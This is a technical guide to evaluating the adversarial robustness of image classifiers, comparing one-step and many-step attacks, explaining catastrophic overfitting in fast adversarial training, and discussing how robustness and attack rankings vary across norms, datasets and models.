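JSMA is still useful as a quick first attack on inputs with up to a few hundred features. It suits binary features that an attacker can only switch on, because each change then has a fixed size. If the model is also nearly linear, picking the features with the largest derivatives is close to the best strategy. JSMA is also the right choice for reproducing an older result, but the Taylor version is a better default for a new evaluation.

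If JSMA fails to break a model within the budget, the evaluator should run σ-zero when the budget counts features separately, or Sparse-PGD when it counts whole pixels. In both cases the evaluator should also run Sparse-RS with around 10,000 queries per image, because the model trained against Sparse-PGD looked 20 points more robust when Sparse-RS was left out. For a targeted test, the evaluator can add Carlini and Wagner's attack and the targeted form of Sparse-RS.

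## Reading the gap between one-step and many-step attacks

When FGSM and PGD attack the same model under the same norm and budget, PGD normally reduces accuracy more. Both results are upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, so the lower one is the better estimate. The gap between them shows how badly the gradient at the original input predicts the loss at other inputs within the budget.

### Why the two attacks disagree

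*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that FGSM finds the highest loss in an L-infinity ball if the gradient is constant throughout it. A weaker condition is enough: if no derivative changes sign inside the ball, the loss is highest at the corner FGSM chooses, and PGD ends up there too. A two-class linear classifier always meets this condition, so its gap is zero. With three or more classes, even a linear classifier can have a small gap, because the cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, and these weights change as the input moves.

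In a neural network, changing one feature can reverse the effect of another. Suppose changes of δ₁ and δ₂ to two features change the loss by

$$\Delta L=\delta_1+0.2\,\delta_2-0.6\,\delta_1\delta_2,$$

with ε = 1, and the model answers wrongly if the loss rises by more than 1. Both derivatives are positive at the original input, so FGSM raises both features by 1. The loss rises by only 0.6 and the attack fails. But the derivative for the second feature is 0.2 − 0.6δ₁, which becomes negative once δ₁ exceeds 1/3. PGD with a step of 0.25 raises both features twice, then starts lowering the second. At the fifth step it reaches (1, −0.25), where the loss has risen by 1.1 and the answer is wrong. If it continues, it reaches the maximum of 1.4 at (1, −1).

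The gap usually gets smaller as the budget ε does. Halving a change to the input halves its linear effect on the loss but cuts the leading effect of curvature to a quarter. Mądry and colleagues noted that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those PGD finds.

### The tables of Mądry and colleagues

The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples has a moderate gap between its accuracy under one-step and many-step attacks. The table gives the model's accuracy at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the last row shows a later result from Croce and Hein.

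| Attack | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 31.2 points |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 6.1 points |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 4.2 points |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 1.8 points |

FGSM alone accounts for three-quarters of the drop in accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, so the loss is fairly close to linear around most of the vulnerable images. However, an evaluator who used only FGSM would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 12 points.

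The model trained on the seven-step attack. Seven steps of 2 cannot move a pixel across the full range of 16, but 20 steps can, and they give the attack more time to correct its direction. The model's accuracy was only 4.2 points lower against the longer attack, so its robustness did not collapse.

Three years later, AutoAttack lowered the bound by less than two percentage points. Croce and Hein measured 87.14% accuracy before the attack, so they may have tested slightly different weights. The small change is good evidence that the model's robust accuracy is not far below 44%, since AutoAttack includes different losses and a gradient-free search.

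On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the corresponding model had 98.8% accuracy on unmodified images and 95.6% under FGSM. PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2% with 40 steps, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The gap between FGSM and the strongest PGD run is 6.3 points, smaller than the 10.3 points on CIFAR-10. But FGSM caused only a third of the total drop on MNIST (3.2 of 9.5 points), so it was a much worse guide to the model's robustness than on CIFAR-10. It helps to report the gap both in points and as a share of the total drop.

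AutoAttack later reduced the MNIST figure to 88.50%. Square Attack, its gradient-free random search, accounted for almost all of the reduction, reaching 88.56% by itself. Both versions of Auto-PGD in the ensemble reached only 90.57%. This model's gradients helped attacks find adversarial examples, but not all of them.

### How training changes the gap

Mądry and colleagues also trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in two other ways:

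| Training data | Unattacked | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The ordinary network has a gap of 29 points. FGSM shows that it is vulnerable, and PGD shows that it has almost no robustness at this budget. The FGSM-trained network looks the most robust of the three under FGSM but misclassifies every image under PGD. Its loss on its own training examples was also lower than the PGD-trained network's, 0.006 compared with 0.022, so the training loss did not reveal this failure.

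Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain this failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training on one-step examples rewards a low loss at the single point that the attack produces. A network can achieve this by having a low loss throughout the ball, as the designer wants, or by curving the loss surface near each image so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. Both give the same low training loss, but the second only weakens the one-step attack and doesn't make the network robust.

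"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" tested an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on one-step ImageNet examples. On 1,000 test images, it compared the loss after one step with the highest loss an iterative attack found. The one-step loss was 19% of the highest loss for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's gradient had an average size of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, so it had not vanished, but it pointed in a direction that was less useful to the attacker.

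One-step examples made on other networks were also more effective than those made on the network itself. At ε = 16/256, the white-box attack gave an error rate of 26.6%, while examples from an ordinary Inception v4 gave 36.3%. An attacker who has the weights can also use examples from other networks, so the white-box error rate understated the network's vulnerability.

### Label leaking

The FGSM-trained network in the table is more accurate on attacked images than on unmodified ones. The attack must have corrected the network's predictions on at least 4.8% of the test images. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, in which a network learns to recognise the true class from the perturbation itself.

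Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. On ImageNet, this leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports instead that networks trained on one-step examples did better on attacked images even when the attack did not use the true label. The paper proposes that this happens because, over a range of small budgets, a step in the FGSM direction lowers the loss instead of raising it. An evaluator can check this by comparing the loss on each image before and after the step, which needs no extra gradient.

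Robust accuracy does not show label leaking because it can never exceed accuracy on the unaltered images. To detect label leaking, an evaluator also needs the accuracy on all the altered images, including those the model got wrong before they were altered.

One-step results can be unreliable even when the attack avoids label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues trained their main ImageNet network on single steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the true label. At ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the network was 74.5% accurate against the same one-step attack but only 3.0% accurate against the iterative version, barely above the 1.8% of an ordinary network. Against the basic iterative method, its accuracy was 23.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's 26.4%.

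### A random step before the gradient

If the loss bends sharply only near the original image, an attack can move away from the image before it computes the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues designed a one-step attack that does this, often called R+FGSM:

$$x'=x+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(r),\qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}}=x'+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big),$$

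where $r$ is a list of random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The first step moves every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, and the second moves it by ε/2 in the direction that raises the loss at the new point. If the two moves agree, the pixel changes by ε. If they disagree, it returns to its original value.

On a linear loss, the random step in R+FGSM wastes half the budget. Its effects cancel on average, so the expected rise in the loss is only half that of FGSM. Yet Tramèr and colleagues found that R+FGSM was significantly stronger than FGSM at the same ε. The gradient a short distance from the image must have been a much better guide than the gradient at the image itself.

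"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" reports that R+FGSM, which takes a small random step before applying FGSM, is stronger than FGSM even on models without adversarial training. This advantage therefore does not prove that a defence has masked its gradients. R+FGSM is still a useful quick check because it needs only one gradient per image. If it leaves much lower accuracy than FGSM, the FGSM result is misleading.

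### Catastrophic overfitting

A random start can also make FGSM useful for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step examples that began at a uniformly random point in the ball. They then attacked the networks at 8/255 using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

| Training attack | Unattacked accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
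| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training with the 10/255 step took 12 minutes, and PGD training took 69. A model from Wong and colleagues later kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly less than the model of Mądry and colleagues. On small MNIST networks, exact verification at ε = 0.1 gave 96.8% robust accuracy after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, so evaluators should not assume that every model trained this way has masked gradients.

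The two networks with 0.00% had suffered what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During training, a network first becomes fairly robust to PGD, then loses that robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

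They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball. Within one epoch it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a similar change in the average loss of another CIFAR-10 network. Early in FGSM training, FGSM and PGD attacks raised the loss by similar amounts, but by the end PGD raised it far more. With PGD training, the two losses stayed close throughout. Measuring both losses during training can therefore reveal a collapse that does not show up in the training loss.

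FGSM training with a random start still fails, but at a larger perturbation budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255 and the random-start version up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start version also ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. Training with two-step PGD collapsed too, at still larger budgets.

### What causes the collapse

Wong and colleagues suspected a lack of variety in the training examples. Without a random start, FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so a network might learn to resist only those changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD examples after setting every pixel's change to +ε or −ε. The resulting network kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so including changes smaller than ε was evidently unnecessary.

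They argued that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. If the start is uniform and the step is α, with α between 0 and 2ε, the typical L2 length of the change is

$$\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}},$$

ignoring the limits on pixel values. For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about the length of an FGSM change of 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Both runs stopped training before a collapse could ruin the result.

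Andriushchenko and Flammarion also reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Their stronger evidence is that adding a penalty on low gradient alignment, called GradAlign, prevented the collapse even at 32/255, though it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. This supports the view that FGSM training fails when the loss stops being locally linear. It does not explain why training moves the weights into that state and does not bring them back.

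In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 100 batches, where a batch is the small group of images used for one update. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%.

Pan also saved a moving average of the weights, which changes more slowly than they do. The average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then tested points on the straight line between the average and the current weights. For networks that had already collapsed, accuracy under PGD fell along this line by 69% to 77% of its starting value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Reversing the change would therefore have done little to lower the training loss.

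This explains why the collapse persists better than it explains why it starts. In plain FGSM training, the weights drift in a persistent direction and eventually pull their average along, so resetting them to that average did not fix the method. Pan's informal theory instead treats the movement as random drift, which averaging should mostly cancel. Resetting did work with a different one-step method, which had collapsed in half its runs without resets. With resets, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, though only one needed a reset. Pan notes that four successes are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

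*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a network learns to give to a particular trigger pattern. Here, the trigger would be the one-step perturbation. This fits with label leaking, where the perturbation helps the network find the right class. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. This loss accompanies the collapse, but the finding does not show which causes the other.

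Researchers have good evidence that a breakdown of local linearity makes the one-step attack ineffective, and that the training loss does little to correct this breakdown. They have not settled what starts it. An evaluator who uses only a short PGD attack may miss the breakdown. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the model. Starting from the original image, three such steps cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 budget. Wong and colleagues detected collapses during training with five-step PGD on one batch, but a final evaluation needs a longer attack.

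### Four patterns and the next test

In the table, an attack succeeds if it causes a large drop in accuracy. The table applies to white-box attacks that use the same norm, budget and test images.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD both succeed | The model is not robust at this budget | Run PGD at smaller budgets to find where accuracy begins to fall |
| FGSM fails, PGD succeeds | The gradient at the input is misleading, perhaps because of one-step training | Double the PGD steps and add restarts until accuracy stops falling, then run AutoAttack |
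| FGSM and PGD both fail | The model is robust, or neither attack can use its gradients | Run PGD with the DLR loss, then Square Attack |
| FGSM leaves lower accuracy than PGD | The PGD run is faulty, or the gradients are masked | Check the PGD step size and saved points, then run Square Attack |

If the one-step and many-step attacks both succeed, a stronger attack at the same budget can add little, though the model may still be robust at a smaller budget. A gap near zero does not show that a model is robust, since a fragile linear classifier also has no gap.

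When PGD succeeds after FGSM fails, the altered images prove that the model is vulnerable. It is still uncertain how much further accuracy would fall under a better attack. Better attacks lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model by less than two more percentage points, but other models have lost much more.

Results are hardest to interpret when both the one-step and many-step attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues that had 93.52% accuracy before any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 89.48%, which would have made the defence look extraordinarily robust. Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 0.00%, and Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 35.82%. On a model by Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks in AutoAttack. It reduced accuracy to 20.44%, compared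 with 32.34% for the best gradient attack. Counting an image as correct only if it withstood all four attacks lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy to 18.50%. The table therefore recommends changing both the loss and the type of search.

A well-run PGD attack should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM does, because every FGSM example is also inside the ball that PGD searches. If FGSM lowers accuracy more, PGD may have used steps that were too small, or the evaluator may have tested only its last point. If the settings are sound, the gradients along PGD's path may be less useful than the size of FGSM's single jump. Including the FGSM example among PGD's candidates makes this result impossible, but it also hides the sign of a problem, so the evaluator should first record the results of each attack separately.

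A few images that only FGSM breaks are not a concern. PGD raises the loss, which does not always change the predicted class, and it can get stuck on individual images. Lower accuracy under FGSM than under PGD across the whole test set is a warning sign, as is a large number of images that only FGSM breaks. The two attacks can also give equal accuracy while breaking different images, so the evaluator should count how many images each attack alone breaks.

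The last pattern means something different when the examples come from another model. Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with examples made on a normally trained copy. The network kept 85.6% accuracy under FGSM and 86.0% under PGD. Kurakin and colleagues had already found that many-step examples tend to transfer less well between models, so FGSM can lower accuracy more than PGD here even if both attacks work correctly.

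### Smooth attack paths and robustness

Curvature can make FGSM fail, so a smooth path under PGD might seem to indicate a robust model. Durgule tested this on Fashion-MNIST with the two adversarially trained networks whose loss curves were nearly the same at ε = 0.1. For each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule recorded the loss, gradient and prediction along one 20-step path from a random start.

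The study measured smoothness by the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. Both networks had similar accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1, but the one trained at ε = 0.2 was far more robust at ε = 0.2, despite its less stable gradients. Stable gradients were therefore not necessary for robustness, nor did they indicate greater robustness.

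Durgule preferred to record the step at which each image was first misclassified. The ordinary network mostly failed at the first step, while the network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. This measure separates fragile models from robust ones, but it largely repeats the accuracy measurement, because the images never misclassified are also counted as correct after the attack. It probably separates the two robust networks less well than Durgule suggests. Their accuracies at ε = 0.1 imply that about 85% and 89% of the images they first classified correctly remained correct under attack, so the two distributions cannot differ much.

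The study covered one small architecture and one dataset, and did not include AutoAttack. Low gradient similarity on the more robust network could come from a flat loss surface, as Durgule suggests, or from partly masked gradients. Square Attack would help distinguish these explanations because it does not use gradients.

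## Comparing results across norms, datasets and models

Suppose a model keeps 20% accuracy when an attacker may change 12 pixels, and 88% when the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε = 0.3. These two limits have no common unit, so the results don't show that the model resists small changes to every pixel better than changes to a few pixels. A smaller pixel limit or a larger ε could reverse which accuracy is higher.

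### A few large changes or many small ones

An L0 result measures sensitivity to large changes in a few features, and an L-infinity result measures sensitivity to small changes in all of them. Two linear classifiers show that these are separate properties. Each takes 100 features ranging from 0 to 1. On an input where every feature is 0.5, both give a score of 1, and the attacker must lower the score to 0.

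| Classifier | L-infinity change needed | Features needed under L0 |
|---|---|---|
| A: every weight is 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| B: one weight is 2, the others are 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Model B withstands an L-infinity change five times as large as model A does, but an attacker needs to change 20 times as many features to fool A, so neither is more robust overall. A model that does well under L-infinity and badly under L0, like B, may depend heavily on a few features, while a model with the opposite pattern, like A, may add up weak evidence from many.

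### An L-infinity defence under L0 attack

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested the L-infinity-trained model of Mądry and colleagues under three norms. They compared it with an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) and with their own model, ABS, which learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best explains the image. They also tested two models that first round every pixel to black or white. For each norm, the table gives accuracy against all the attacks combined.

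| Model | Unattacked | L0, 12 pixels | L2, 1.5 | L-infinity, 0.3 | Median pixels to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 19% | 8% | 0% | 9 |
| CNN with rounding | 98.5% | 38% | 3% | 64% | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 0% | 35% | 88% | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 78% | 80% | 8% | 22 |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 82% | 39% | 77% | 36 |

A different model is the most accurate under each norm. The model of Mądry and colleagues is the most accurate under L-infinity but the least accurate under L0, where it does worse than a network with no defence. Most of the L0 results come from an attack that adds random black and white pixels until the model misclassifies the image, then restores as many as it can. Even without the second step, the attack fooled the Mądry model with a median of 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the ordinary CNN.

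The L-infinity ranking also depends on ε. At ε = 0.3, Mądry et al.'s model leads ABS with rounding by 11 points, but at ε = 0.35 it would be far behind.

Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 gave a CNN 64% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 without adversarial training, because adding 0.3 to a black pixel does not take it past 0.5. Rounding would help much less with photographs, whose pixels have many intermediate values. This is one reason not to rank models across datasets. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, yet Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model keeps about twice the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model. Much of that difference comes from the data.

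A comparison across norms also needs a strong attack for each norm. Under L2, the model of Mądry and colleagues kept 88% accuracy against the iterative gradient attack but 37% against the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) traced both weaknesses to the model's first layer, which Mądry and colleagues had already suspected was hiding the gradient. The layer's three strongest filters respond only to pixels above 0.3 or 0.7. An L-infinity attacker who can add at most 0.3 to a black pixel cannot activate them, but an attacker who can make larger changes to a few pixels can. Below the threshold, a filter's derivative is zero, so the gradient does not show which pixels to raise.

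### Why the norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can be robust in both L-infinity and L1, the norm that adds up the absolute changes. Their proof uses data with one strong feature and many weak ones.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features is a random number with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless, but the sum of all of them averages 300 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

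An L-infinity change of 0.06 moves the average of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so their sum points to the wrong label. The same change hardly affects the strong feature. An L1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it moves the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

After the L-infinity attack, an input labelled +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An input labelled −1 has the same pattern after the L1 attack flips its strong feature. A classifier can't tell these two inputs apart, but their labels are opposite, so it classifies one correctly only when it gets the other wrong. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and their average is no better than guessing. The L1 attack changes only the strong feature, so the conclusion also holds for an L0 budget of one.

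The theorem shows that such a conflict is possible, but not that it exists in photographs. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data.

### Training against several norms

To see whether real data has a similar conflict, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against several norms at once. For each training image, they ran an attack in every norm and trained either on all the results or only on the one with the highest loss. The second method did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and about 7.8 in L1:

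| Trained against | Unattacked | L-infinity | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The last column, usually called union accuracy, counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under the attacks in both norms. If robustness in one norm didn't conflict with robustness in the other, one network could reach 66.2%, the lower of the scores from the two networks trained against a single norm. The best network fell five points short. L1 training also carried over better to the other norm, with the L1-trained network keeping 53.4% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and the L-infinity-trained network only 16.4% under L1 attacks.

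On MNIST, networks trained against a single norm kept 91.1% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, 78.5% under L1 attacks and 71.8% under L2 attacks. The best network trained against all three had a union accuracy of 52.4%. Part of the loss came from gradient masking, because this network also learned to threshold pixels.

Training time grows in proportion to the number of norms trained against. Union accuracy covers only attacks that make one kind of change per image. When Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between L-infinity noise and a small rotation or shift, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained against both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

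Later methods have improved union accuracy only slowly. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlated weights to a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh. With this penalty, a small CIFAR-10 network reached a union accuracy of 37.5% at budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity, 1.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The 2024 method alone reached 37.1%, and the 2019 method reached 35.6%.

In the same paper, a network trained with the same penalty but only against L-infinity attacks had 82.9% accuracy on unmodified images and 46.5% under L-infinity attack. Training against three norms gave broader protection but lowered these figures to 74.9% and 43.4%.

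With the L1 budget kept at 12 and the L∞ and L2 budgets reduced to 2/255 and 0.5, union accuracy was 59.9%. Accuracy was lowest under L1, whereas at the larger budgets it was lowest under L2. The norm under which a model is weakest therefore depends on the budgets as well as the model.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports results on two datasets with more classes, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 each. Its method combines several specialised networks and adjusts how it uses them for each input. Union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity was 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.9% and 37.5% for the best earlier method in its comparison.

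Most published models are protected in only one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower in the worst norm than under L-infinity. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 model and measured how training against each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. Total losses exceeded total gains.

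Papers also use the word "union" differently. It usually means the share of images that withstand both L-infinity and L2 attacks, but *Generalist++* (2025) defines it as the average of the accuracies under the two attacks. Averaging hides how few images withstand both. For Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, the average would be about 44%, while only 16.4% of images withstood both.

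### Ranking 576 attacks

Rankings of attacks are as sensitive to the setting as rankings of models. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split well-known attacks into six components and recombined them in every possible way:

| Component | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, CW, DLR, or just the true class's logit |
| Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none |
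| Norm | L0, L2 or L-infinity |
| Random start | Yes or no |
| Change of variables | Yes or no |
| Step rule | Plain gradient steps, Adam, Auto-PGD's rule, or FAB's rule |

The DeepFool and FAB attacks repeatedly move the input towards an estimate of the nearest decision boundary. The change of variables rewrites each pixel so that it can't leave the valid range. Adam is a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each feature. The options give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, eight of which were already known. PGD, for example, uses cross-entropy, L-infinity, a random start and plain steps, with no saliency map.

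The researchers compared every attack with the theoretical Pareto Ensemble Attack, which at each budget has the lowest model accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved. An attack's score is the area between its accuracy-budget curve and the ensemble's, so a smaller area means a stronger attack. No single attack matched the ensemble at every budget. The ensemble uses one attack for the whole test set at each budget, so it can be weaker than counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

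They also extended the budget to include computing time:

$$\text{budget}=\|\delta\|_p+\theta\cdot\text{time},$$

with θ between 0, which ignores time, and 2. This penalises attacks like JSMA that need the whole Jacobian. But it adds a distance to a running time, so a faster computer could change the ranking.

Before using the area score, the team measured the budget that each attack needed to push an ordinary network's accuracy on MNIST below 1%. JSMA needed a normalised L0 budget of 0.17 and ranked about 30th of the 192 L0 attacks. The best L0 attack, which used Adam, the DLR loss and no saliency map, needed 0.10. The differences were smaller under L-infinity, where the best attack needed 0.22, Auto-PGD with DLR needed 0.24, and PGD, which ranked 49th, needed 0.29.

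These ranks apply to modified versions of the attacks. The study's JSMA was untargeted and changed one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which the researchers found at least as effective. Their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack used a fixed constant instead of searching for the best one, as the original does.

The 1% accuracy target was a poor measure of attacks. DeepFool and FAB lowered accuracy sharply with almost no change to the images, but they counted as complete failures because they never got it below 1%. JSMA's saliency map looked worse than DeepFool's by this measure, but did better in the later area-based tests of L0 attacks on MNIST.

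Sheatsley and colleagues then ranked all 576 attacks by area on seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, two sets of network traffic, one of phishing websites and one of malware. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

| Change in the setting | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting computing time (MNIST) | Order changes considerably | Order changes gradually | Order hardly changes |
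| Switching dataset, CIFAR-10 excluded | Order hardly changes | Order changes moderately | Order stays similar for similar kinds of data |

Under L-infinity, the rankings on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were almost identical, as were those on the two network traffic datasets. The CIFAR-10 ranking did not resemble any other dataset's ranking in any norm, which the researchers attribute to its much larger number of features. The rankings also changed between norms, especially between L0 and L-infinity, so an attack's success in one of these two norms is a poor predictor of its success in the other.

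Adversarial training could greatly change how attacks ranked. On MNIST under L2, with time ignored, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. An evaluator who picks an attack because it breaks undefended models may therefore choose one of the worst for testing a defence.

To find out which attack components mattered, the team tested 1,690 hypotheses, each stating that one option is better than another in a given setting. Attacks did worse with the change of variables in all 86 significant results about it. A random start helped in 61% of the significant comparisons, but it mostly hurt L0 attacks on MNIST because it uses up most of the pixel budget at once. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of comparisons on the robust model, compared with about 51% on the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that this is partly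 because adversarial training had used cross-entropy. Between ordinary and robust models, 334 of the 1,690 results changed by ten points or more, so a minority of the comparisons accounts for most of the change in the rankings.

### What a fair comparison needs

Podder and Ghosh (2024) ran FGSM, PGD, JSMA and three other attacks on small networks in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their main results, on MNIST, include the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the altered image is closer to the original. The last column gives the equivalent root-mean-square change per pixel, for pixels on a 0-to-1 scale.

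| Attack | Accuracy | PSNR | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10% | 22.5 | 0.075 |
| Basic iterative method | 2% | 22.6 | 0.075 |
| PGD | 1.4% | 13.5 | 0.21 |
| JSMA | 7.5% | 23.6 | 0.066 |
| DeepFool | 1.0% | 2.6 | 0.74 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.7% | 13.4 | 0.21 |

Attacks should be compared at equal budgets. The paper gives ε = 0.1 for FGSM but no budget for PGD. PGD changed the images by a root-mean-square of 0.21, which is impossible with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, so it must have had at least twice the budget of FGSM. The lower accuracy under PGD is therefore weak evidence that it is the better attack. FGSM and the basic iterative method changed the images by about the same amount, so that comparison supports the paper's conclusion that many steps work better than one.

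Podder and Ghosh name DeepFool as the most effective attack, but it changed images by 0.74 per pixel, which is enough to destroy most of them. DeepFool is designed to find small changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack also made a large change and still failed almost completely, though it succeeds on nearly every image in other studies. Both results suggest faulty settings or code, and an evaluator should investigate them before ranking the attacks.

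Measuring the size of a JSMA perturbation requires a count of changed pixels, which cannot be determined from PSNR. The PSNR of 23.6 is consistent with three or four pixels going from black to white, or with about 345 pixels changing by 0.1.

Every attack should run on the same trained weights and the same images, and images that the model already misclassifies should be handled the same way for each attack. Because the original JSMA is designed to make the model predict a chosen class, the evaluator has to either run it against every wrong class or give FGSM and PGD the same target.

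Podder and Ghosh describe their computer but don't report how much computation each attack used. Step counts are not enough to compare attacks, because JSMA needs more backward passes per step than PGD. Even with the shortcut that needs only two passes per step, JSMA can take 1,008 passes to attack one MNIST image with all nine targets, enough for 50 runs of 20-step PGD. An evaluator can either give the iterative attacks equal numbers of passes or show how accuracy falls as each uses more.

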